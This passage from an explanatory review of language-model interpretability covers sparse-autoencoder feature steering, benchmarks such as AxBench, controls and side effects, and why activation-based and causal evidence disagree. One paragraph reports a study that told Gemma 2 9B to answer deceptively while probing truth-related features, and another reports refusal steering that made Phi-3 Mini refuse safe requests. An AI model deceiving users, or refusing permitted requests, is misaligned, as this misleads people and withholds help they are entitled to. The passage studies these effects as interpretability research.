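| Difference in averages | Adds the average activity with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | Adds the decoder direction | 0.191 | 0.140 |
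| SAE feature, chosen by AUROC | Adds the decoder direction | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The features that were much better at detecting the concepts were no better at steering. The detection averages also include other layers and a second model, but the detection gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

Prompting did best by far. Jørgensen and Hansen call this comparison somewhat unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. Prompting is still the better choice for anyone who just wants text about a concept. For judging interpretations, the difference in averages is a more informative baseline because, like an SAE feature, it is a single direction that the researcher adds to the model's activity. This baseline clearly beat the SAE features at layer 20 and was slightly ahead at layer 31.

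These results don't show that SAE features in general can't steer a model, because a low score can also mean that the description was wrong or that the benchmark used the wrong feature for the concept.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues argue that many features are unsuitable for steering and that researchers can identify them beforehand. Their method starts with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it reached the model's output unchanged. They find these tokens by applying the model's final normalisation and output weights to the direction, a technique called the logit lens.

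The input score measures how far the tokens that activate the feature overlap with this list. The researchers take at least 20 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the 20 promoted tokens

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature really does promote the listed tokens. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. In each run they take the most likely of the 20 tokens, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and compute

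P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The rank has almost no effect on the output score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th, and in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a rank that high changes P by less than 0.05%. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the most likely listed token.

Two features in Gemma 2 2B show the contrast between input and output scores. One, in layer 8, fires on "primary", and its promoted tokens are variants of the same word. It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. When this feature was amplified at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and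 an output score of 0.81. At its best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, and only a few scored high on both. Features in the first half of each model typically had high input scores, those in the last third typically had high output scores, and those in the middle tended to score low on both.

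The few features with two high scores had odd effects when amplified. One that fires on "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and one that fires on "long" produced "term". Like the "primary" feature, they seem to make the model continue as if the word had just appeared in the text.

Such features are rare partly because of how the two scores are defined. To score high on both, a feature has to fire on a word and promote the same word next, and English seldom repeats a word immediately. A feature that fires on "her" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, even if its trigger were clear. So the finding doesn't show that features with understandable inputs rarely have understandable effects.

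Layer also matters in other studies, but the pattern differs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers and had little influence in later ones, though they tested only a modest number of examples. They also noticed that activations grow with depth, so an intervention of a given strength may be smaller relative to the activations in a late layer.

### What selection by output score gains

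Arad and colleagues first counted how many of the 20 promoted tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Later layers have higher output scores, but that doesn't explain the whole gain, because selecting features by output score also raised the average among later layers alone, from about 0.8.

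This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the word count depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench is more independent because its judge looks for the described concept.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

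They report a nearly threefold improvement over the published result. But their scores were higher even before they removed any features. They attribute this difference to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Removing features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total improvement came from rerunning the benchmark.

Selecting features also removes the concepts that go with the rejected features, whereas the published scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would test every method on the concepts that remain. The output score seems useful for choosing which features to steer, but it can't help with a concept that has no good feature.

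### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features with subject tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums instead of descriptions from a language model. Users of these forums tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen treated each SAE feature as a detector for each tag. A feature predicted the tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and they chose the share that gave the best score.

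The score was a calibrated F1, which replaces the tag's real base rate with a fixed one, π₀, so that rare and common tags are comparable. With recall r and false positive rate f, it equals

calibrated F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − π₀)/π₀)

They set π₀ to 0.001, which penalises false positives heavily. A feature that finds half the tagged posts with a false positive rate of 0.1% scores 0.40, while one that finds 90% with a false positive rate of 1% scores only 0.15. If π₀ were 0.5, the second feature would score higher, at 0.94 to the first's 0.67. The strict setting favours features that fire throughout posts about a subject over those that also respond to passing mentions. However, ordinary F1 also seemed to work well in a later run, so the calibration may not be essential.

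They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They used some of 20 instructions to choose a steering strength for each match and the rest to test it. They also kept the SAE's reconstruction error, which Arad and colleagues had left out.

The selected features steered much better than AxBench had reported. On several forums, their average score was about equal to the published score for LoRA, but still below that for prompting. The researchers tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, then checked that the method still worked on another layer and the other four forums.

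That supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's subtitle, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem easier, because prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags and instructions. Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and following instructions.

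The researchers also tested which changes mattered. SAEs with fewer active features per token did not steer much better, and the output-score filter helped only modestly. Features chosen by their match with the tags steered better than random features, even when both groups kept their original descriptions and the output-score filter was off. Features that detect a subject well can therefore also steer well, at least for popular subjects and when the researcher keeps only the best matches. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not use the method to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs they tried.

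### Natural and exaggerated strength

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a feature's direction at a particular strength can produce a particular output, but not that the model uses the feature that way at ordinary strength.

A direction can promote a word by raising its logit. Suppose each unit of a feature's activation adds 0.2 to the logit of "bridge", and the word starts with a probability of 0.01%. An ordinary activation of 2 adds 0.4 to the logit and raises the probability to about 0.015%, so the text will almost never change. An activation of 50 adds 10 to the logit and raises the probability to about 69%. The steered model then produces the word constantly, although the feature normally contributes very little to it. Large edits can also push later layers into states they never enter naturally, so their effects may differ in kind from those of ordinary activations.

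*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that text at a median activation of the Golden Gate feature was "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's rating scale. Steering the feature at ten times its maximum activation gives little evidence of what it does in such text.

Steering also changes how long a feature stays active. An SAE feature normally fires on a few tokens, but steering usually keeps it active on all of them. The resulting sequence of activations can be unnatural even if the steering strength is within the feature's natural range.

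The effect of amplifying a feature sometimes changes with the strength of the amplification. Ronge and colleagues had Llama continue "My favorite sport is" while they amplified a tennis feature. The unaltered model wrote about baseball. At a strength of 1 it wrote about soccer and basketball, and it wrote about tennis only at 2. When they amplified a feature for coffee's effects on health, the favourite drink in the model's output changed to coffee at 5 and to hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. Each result is a single continuation, so some of the changes may be due to chance. If baseball and soccer were almost equally likely, almost any small edit could have switched them.

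Steering can still correct a feature's description. When Ronge and colleagues turned down the coffee feature that also fires on "coffin", a model completing a sentence about a funeral wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Since the two words mean the same thing, this is good evidence that the feature promotes words beginning with "coff", whatever they mean.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label. This is too strong if the label is also supposed to describe what activates the feature or what the model relies on it for. The labels in their own work have better support than steering alone provides, because they also predicted when each feature fired. They would still have to ablate those features to find out whether the model needs them to write about baseball or history.

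A feature's output can look like evidence of a mental process that the feature doesn't represent. Suppose a feature detects the word "wait" and also promotes it. Amplifying the feature makes the model write "wait", and the model may then recheck its answer, because people in its training text often rechecked things after writing that word. The feature could cause all of this without representing reflection. The candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues studied often responded to stock phrases in a similar way. One way to check is to insert "wait" at the same places in an unsteered answer. If the model rechecks its work just as often, the word is enough to explain the effect.

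### Controls for steering

The first control, as with ablation, is an edit of the same size along a random direction. It shows how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model, and how often the judge reports the concept when nothing promotes it. But it is a weak test of the feature's description, because most random directions don't promote any particular set of words. Steering with other features from the same layer is a stricter control. If an unrelated feature produces as much medical advice as the "medical advice" feature, the description has little support.

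Steering an unrelated feature for comparison also helps to explain side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified a feature to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so excessive refusal can't explain the lower scores. Steering an unrelated feature caused similar drops, which suggests that they came from steering itself and had little to do with refusal.

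Researchers should report results at several strengths, including the feature's median and maximum natural activations, so that readers can see if the concept appears only at, say, ten times the maximum. A strength that does no harm may also be too weak to steer the output. Ronge and colleagues make this objection to Anthropic's experiment with 29 features, which found that strengths between −5 and 5 didn't significantly affect scores on a broad knowledge test. That test didn't measure whether the features changed the output as their descriptions implied.

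Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of side effect. Steering can damage fluency and unrelated abilities, change behaviour closely related to the target, or weaken that related behaviour only on unusual inputs. A researcher who turns down a "medical advice" feature would first check whether the model can still write and do arithmetic, then whether it still tells people to call an ambulance in an emergency, and finally whether it does so when the person writes in slang or another language.

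An average score can hide these effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the original models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the overall measures did not reveal. Researchers therefore need to count how often steering makes each kind of output more or less common, and read some of the steered texts.

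## When activation evidence and causal evidence disagree

A description can correctly predict when a feature fires but poorly predict what happens when someone edits the feature. Few studies have tested both kinds of prediction in the same network, and most of those found only weak agreement between them.

### Neuron descriptions tested both ways

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. About 1,700 of roughly 300,000 descriptions scored that high. For each sampled description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description.

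On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of their firings were on such phrases. The paper treats the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so it reports a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Treating the firing as the prediction would swap the two. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the simulation scores, but those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

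Some false firings were on words that meant nearly the opposite of the description. A neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes" fired about as strongly on words such as "major" and "drastic". Another, described as responding to "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that didn't follow "on". Most false firings, however, were on text with no clear connection to the description.

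For the causal test, the researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs correctly and that depend on a concept. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They copied some neurons' activations into this run from the run on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers measured how often the answer changed as expected over 256 pairs of prompts per task.

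They tested neurons in groups, since a concept may be spread over many of them. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked neurons in three ways and patched the top 1%, 6% and so on up to all of them. Ranking neurons by the score of a GPT-4 description that names the concept worked about as well as random order, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Ranking them by how selectively they fired on the concept's tokens in the test prompts worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

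The ranking that worked also used only activations. The causal test therefore counts against GPT-4's descriptions, and shows that activations measured on a task's own prompts can be a good guide to which groups of neurons matter for that task. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as expected, but other neurons may carry the same information, and later components may compensate for the change. The study doesn't show whether descriptions with a high F1 do better on the causal test, because it didn't compare each neuron's F1 with its causal result.

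### Interpretable SAEs and SAEs that steer well

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs with features that are easier to describe also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's detection test. To measure steering, they steered with 100 described features from each SAE and scored the answers using AxBench's method. They chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

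They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it equals

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative among those with more than 500 active features per token. Each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

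Many features steer badly whatever their descriptions, so the researchers next looked for the ones that steer well. They amplified each feature and measured how much the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changed. Keeping only the features with large changes roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. But the rank correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22, so it may be zero.

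An SAE's average description score seems to be a poor predictor of how well its best features will steer. Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best, which their data don't support. The steering scores came from the selected features, but the interpretability scores were still averages for each whole SAE, so they don't show whether the selected features are easier or harder to describe than the rest. Scores based on fewer features are also noisier, which pulls a correlation towards zero.

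### Estimating an edit's effect from a gradient

Comparing the two kinds of evidence feature by feature requires measuring the effect of every feature. Ablating 16,384 features one at a time takes 16,384 runs per prompt. Gradient attribution, also called attribution patching, estimates all of these effects from one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust a model's weights.

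The backward pass gives the gradient g, which states how fast the output changes as each entry of the model's activity increases. For an edit Δ, the predicted change in the output is

g · Δ = g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

If the gradient g is (0.5, −0.2, 0) and the edit adds (2, 1, 4), the predicted change is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Ablating a feature with activation f and decoder direction d subtracts fd from the activity, so the predicted change is −f(g · d). The prediction is exact only if the gradient stays constant along the edit, which is roughly true for small edits and often false for large ones.

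Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used gradients to compare the features that a probe reads with those that affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They ranked SAE features once by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the weights of a probe that detects truth in the model's activations, and once by the gradient of the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

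Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's. The comparison also favored the shared features because the researchers had picked them partly for their estimated effect on the answer.

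Part of the mismatch arose because the probe ranking ignored activations. A feature's direction can align perfectly with a probe even if the feature never fires on the statements tested, in which case ablating it does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by both activation and alignment, ablation changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they used alignment alone.

### Why observed activations leave an edit's effect open

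Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that mismatches between activation evidence and causal evidence are to be expected. They consider evidence about how a feature's activation varies with the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, rather than with concept labels. Researchers often use this kind of evidence to decide which features to steer or ablate.

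Suppose a model's activity has two entries. One prompt gives the activity (0, 0) and an output of 0, and another gives (1, 0) and an output of 1. The output might equal the first entry, the first entry plus five times the second, or the first entry minus a hundred times the second. All three rules fit both prompts exactly because the second entry was zero each time. But adding 1 to the second entry would change the output by 0, 5 or −100, depending on the rule.

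The general argument has the same form. Let F(x) be the output when the activity is x, and let a be the activity on one of the observed prompts. Choose any vector z that is perpendicular to all the differences between observed activities, and define a second rule:

G(x) = F(x) + z · (x − a)

On every observed prompt, z · (x − a) is zero, so F and G give the same output. But an edit Δ changes G by z · Δ more than it changes F. If the edit isn't a combination of differences that occur in the data, we can choose z to make z · Δ any number, so the data don't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect.

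A better statistic can't solve this problem. Correlations, probe accuracy and AUROC are all calculated from the observed activations and outputs, so each has the same value under F and G.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group in the test data had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group covered at most ten directions in a space of at least several hundred dimensions. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length was outside these observed directions. That share would shrink with more varied prompts, and the argument doesn't show that the edit's effect would remain undetermined with unlimited data. It also assumes that the researcher has only the data. Someone with the model can compute its gradient, which determines the effect of a small edit in any direction.

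### Three sources of the gap

In the simplest of Guo and colleagues' examples, the activity has two entries that are always equal, and the output equals the second. A linear probe that reads only the first entry fits the data perfectly, but only because the two entries always move together. The probe predicts that adding 1 to the first entry will raise the output by 1. The real effect is zero, because the model never uses that entry.

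Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the probe's prediction, ρ, and the average gradient prediction, α, always splits into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The omitted-variable term, c, comes from other activity that varies with what the probe reads but that the edit doesn't change. It accounts for the whole gap in the example above. It also covers the reverse case, in which the edit changes something the probe doesn't read. For example, if a feature fires on "Turkey" early in a prompt and never on the last token, a probe that reads only the last token predicts that ablating the feature will have no effect, no matter how much the model relies on it.

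The Stein residual, s, arises because the probe fits one straight line across many prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. For example, if the output is the cube of a single activation that is always −1 or 1, the outputs are also −1 and 1. The probe's line then has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points.

The edit-gradient covariance, e, is nonzero when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Ablation often works this way, because it removes more when a feature fires strongly. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so this term is zero.

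The table gives a worked example of each. The last column shows the average change from making the full edit, which follows from the same formulas.

| Activity | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries, always equal | The second entry | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | The cube of the activity | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
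| 0 or 2, equally often | A quarter of the square | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is right and the gradient overestimates the total change in the output. This is because the output is most sensitive at an activity of 2, where the gradient is measured, and becomes less sensitive as the activity falls to 0. The theorem explains how a probe differs from a gradient, but only an experiment can show which is closer to the real effect of a full-sized edit.

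### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran those experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, subtracting two-digit numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to test them. They chose features mainly with FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature by how much its activations help predict the output, while allowing for correlations between features. FDFI yielded 756 feature-task pairs with enough data to test.

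For steering, the gradient's estimate was typically 3% to 5% as large as the probe's. Noise could explain some of that difference, because probes fitted to small groups of prompts have unreliable slopes. If the true values were equal, noise alone would produce typical ratios of 7% to 23%. Tests of individual combinations found a clear gap between the two estimates in 227 of the 756. Both estimates were clearly different from zero in 141 combinations and had opposite signs in 27 of these.

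The researchers then steered the model by small amounts. For 380 combinations with especially large probe slopes, the gradient predicted the direction of the change every time and its size almost exactly. This is a weak test of the gradient, which is by definition the effect of a very small edit, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. But it does show how wrong the probe slopes were, at typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

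Ablation is a harder test because it removes the whole activation. The researchers ablated features one at a time and compared the actual change on each prompt with both predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
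| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The sign figures cover only ablations that had some effect. Gradients were clearly the better predictor, although on the Gemma models they predicted the sign of an effect much more reliably than its size.

The probes' sign scores make them look worse than they are compared with random guessing, which would be right half the time. These probes read only the last token and predicted no change when the feature wasn't active there, and the researchers counted every such prediction as wrong. Reading only the last token explains only part of the gap between the probes and the gradient. The researchers also tried probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt, which almost never predict zero. Those probes still disagreed with the gradient about the sign in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and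 typically gave an effect more than three times as large.

Gradients become unreliable when steering is strong. When the researchers added an amount equal to a feature's highest natural activation, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI combinations. At five times that amount, this was true for 65% to 74%. Anthropic held its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, so a gradient would probably have predicted the result poorly.

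### A top-ranked feature that barely matters

For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the unaltered Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected 39 features for this task, and ablating the one it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. In standardised units, the gradient had predicted changes of 0.012 for the first feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

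The case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that limited the choice to tasks where features chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by FDFI. Only this case qualified. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd feature again had the larger effect, but the probability rose by only about one percentage point. None of the ablations changed the model's top answer.

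The gradient predictions were also wrong for the prompt about Italy when the researchers ablated ten features together. The predictions added up to a rise in the probability of "Italian", but the probability fell. This happened both for the ten features that FDFI ranked highest and for ten chosen by gradient. Adding up predictions for single features ignores how the features interact.

A broader comparison covered 28 combinations of a model and a task. For each, the researchers checked whether each method's top-ranked candidate was the feature that responded most strongly to steering. With steering strength equal to the highest natural activation, the gradient identified that feature in 16 of the 28 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe in one. Random choice would succeed in about three. When the steering was five times as strong, the gradient succeeded in only five.

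The researchers also used each method to choose a set of features on some prompts, then ablated that set on other prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, by probe slope or by a rank test (equivalent to ranking by AUROC) in all 28 combinations. Their average effect was also larger than that of FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the advantage averaged across combinations was too uncertain to rule out zero. The gradient method was designed to find features with large effects, so its success here is expected. A feature can also have a large effect on the answer when its description is wrong.

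The experiments also cover only one layer of each model and only 23 combinations for Llama. The output was always the log-probability of a known short answer, so the results may not hold for free-form text. Even an accurate gradient doesn't show that a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is its only cause.

### When the two kinds of evidence should agree

By the same formula, a probe's prediction matches the gradient when the Stein residual, the edit-gradient covariance and the omitted-variable term are all zero or happen to cancel. The Stein residual is zero if the output is linear in the activity or the activity is normally distributed. The edit-gradient covariance is zero if the edit is the same on every prompt. The omitted-variable term is zero if nothing else that affects the output varies with the feature. For the prediction to match the edit's real effect as well, the edit must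 be small or the response nearly linear.

The condition on other activity is probably the hardest to meet. Guo and colleagues used variance inflation to estimate how much each selected direction overlaps with the rest of the model's activity. Variance inflation equals 1 for a direction uncorrelated with everything else, and 100 for one whose variation is 99% predictable from other directions. Typical values were between 78 and 142.

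Researchers can make agreement more likely through the data they collect. If the concept varies independently of the concepts it usually appears with, as in a test set with good hard negatives, less of the other activity will correlate with the feature. The probe should use activations from the tokens the edit will change, and its target should be the output the researcher wants to affect. The activation ranking that worked for Huang and colleagues met most of these conditions because it came from the task's prompts.

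Some disagreement will remain even with ideal data. Features in early layers often have clear triggers but promote no particular word, so they get high input scores and low output scores. Ablating a feature that the model normally uses can also show little effect because other components compensate. The description of the feature's inputs can still be correct in both cases.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAE features on a task where GPT-2 has to name the person receiving an object. Conditions were unusually favourable because the sentences follow fixed templates and earlier research had already identified the attention heads that carry the names and their order. They trained SAEs on these heads' activity and used F1 to find the features that best detect each name or order. To change the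 recipient from John to Mary, they removed the active feature with the highest F1 for John and added the one with the highest F1 for Mary. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as when they patched in the real activity from a sentence about Mary.

With two newer SAE designs, such edits were competitive with edits that used directions computed from the labelled names, so a high F1 was useful evidence of what a feature would do. But the edits worked better when the researchers instead chose the features that brought the activity closest to that of the real sentence about Mary. SAEs of the standard design did much worse, and worse still when trained on general web text instead of the task's sentences.

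## Studies that apply all three methods to the same features

Simulated physics data is well suited to comparing all three methods because the simulation records what happened in every example. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope with light sensors buried in Antarctic ice.

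### Features in a neutrino model

A neutrino that interacts in the ice produces light, which the sensors record as pulses. The model, PolarBERT, condenses the pulses from one event into a summary of 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses only this summary to predict the neutrino's direction. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the summaries, without labels. On average, 16 features fire per event.

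They split a million events into five sets so that they never tested a feature on the events they had used to find it. They used 85% of the events to train and check the SAE, 7% to find features, 6% to retest them and 2% for interventions.

The main concept was event quality. Some pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, meaning no neighbouring sensor recorded light within a microsecond, so the pulse is more likely to be noise. The researchers called an event clean if flagged pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total light, and auxiliary-dominated if they made up most of both. Leaving out the events in between makes the two classes easier to separate.

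They first ranked features by how well they distinguished the two classes, measured by AUROC. Auxiliary-dominated events tend to be dim, so a feature that responds only to brightness would score well. To check for this, the researchers recalculated AUROC after matching clean and auxiliary-dominated events on five nuisance variables: the number of pulses, the number of unflagged pulses, the total light and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. On matched events, a feature that responds only to brightness should score about 0.5.

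| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| All features in the SAE | 1,024 |
| Ranked highest for clean or auxiliary-dominated events | 13 |
| AUROC of at least 0.75 | 2 |
| AUROC holds up on matched events | 2, plus a weaker one kept as secondary |
| Confirmed on new events | The same 3 |
| Direction head relies on the feature | 0 |

Eleven of the 13 features scored below 0.75 before matching, so matching mainly helped decide which weak features to keep. The secondary feature scored 0.698 before matching and 0.699 after, while a rejected one fell from 0.601 to 0.510. Matching made more difference in a separate search for features related to direction. For 207 features, average activation rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's angle from the vertical, but none passed the matched test.

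The feature for auxiliary-dominated events was tested less strictly. The two classes differ so much in their number of unflagged pulses that matching on this variable left no usable pairs, so the feature's score comes from matching on the other variables. The feature may therefore respond partly to a shortage of unflagged pulses. It was also harder to reproduce. When the researchers trained three more SAEs from different random starting points, none contained a version of it that passed all the controls. All three contained a counterpart of the feature for clean events, and two of these counterparts passed.

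The researchers also added artificial auxiliary pulses to the events themselves, which raised the activation of the auxiliary feature and lowered that of the clean one. Unlike AUROC, this provides causal evidence for the input claim, although the additions also increased the total number of pulses.

### The same features under ablation

A feature counted as causal only if removing it increased the direction error on the relevant events by at least 0.05 degrees, and the increase was clearly larger than for 20 control features that fire about as often. Removing the clean feature increased the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. Copying the features' activations between clean and auxiliary-dominated events had no more effect than the controls did.

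The concept might have been spread across many features, so the researchers also removed 194 features whose activation falls steadily as the share of auxiliary pulses rises. This had no effect either. In one of the other SAEs, removing the equivalent group changed the error by about 10 degrees, but that group included a feature the SAE needs to rebuild the summary properly.

Alternatively, an SAE trained only to rebuild the summary might find the wrong features for this head, so the researchers trained four SAEs to preserve the head's output. The head relied on between 6 and 16 features in each SAE, but none of those features passed validation for any concept tested.

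One feature in the original SAE did have a large effect. The table compares it with the two main validated features.

| Feature | Event that activates it most | AUROC on new events | Lowest AUROC on matched events | Change in direction error when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright events | Compact and bright | 0.91 | 0.79 | +0.03° |
| Auxiliary-dominated events | Sparse, spread over 30 strings of sensors | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.00° |
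| Uninterpreted feature | Not a bright event | 0.56 | 0.56 | +13.5° |

The uninterpreted feature barely distinguished bright events from dim ones (AUROC 0.53), although its average activation rises with an event's total light and a graph of averages would make it look like a brightness feature. Steering didn't support that interpretation either, because both raising and lowering the activation made the direction predictions worse. The researchers think that the feature helps keep the summary in a normal state and that the head doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. Ablation alone would have made it look like the most important of the three features without showing what it means.

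The clean feature mattered for a different task, predicting how large the direction error would be. The researchers trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, to make this prediction from the same summaries. Removing the clean feature increased (1 + predicted error in degrees) by about 36%. The effect was well above the controls in all four SAEs. Removing the auxiliary feature lowered the predicted error, as expected, but the change was large enough to count as an effect in only one of the three SAEs that had such a feature.

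The clean feature was the same in both tests, so whether a model "uses" a feature depends on the task. Researchers who claim that a model relies on a feature therefore have to say which behaviour depends on it, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also conclude. The positive result also makes the earlier negative one more credible, because it shows that the same ablation can detect reliance when it exists.

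The direction head is not very accurate, however, with a median error of 51.3 degrees. The study reports the effects of edits on this head as changes in error, which could partly cancel if an edit improved some predictions and worsened others. The uncertainty head is good at identifying the events on which the direction head does well. The median error was 3.2 degrees among the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, compared with 20.2 degrees among the brightest 20%.

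### The case for going back to neurons

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used an SAE because a single neuron can contribute to several concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this problem is much smaller than the field believes. If so, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training an SAE.

The essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

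A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and combines them:

activation = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) × u

The first factor, called the gate, is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 4, the activation is 7.9 when u is 2 and −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation's magnitude is only about 0.14 for either value of u. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the model's activity, so positive and negative activations change that activity in opposite directions and may need separate descriptions.

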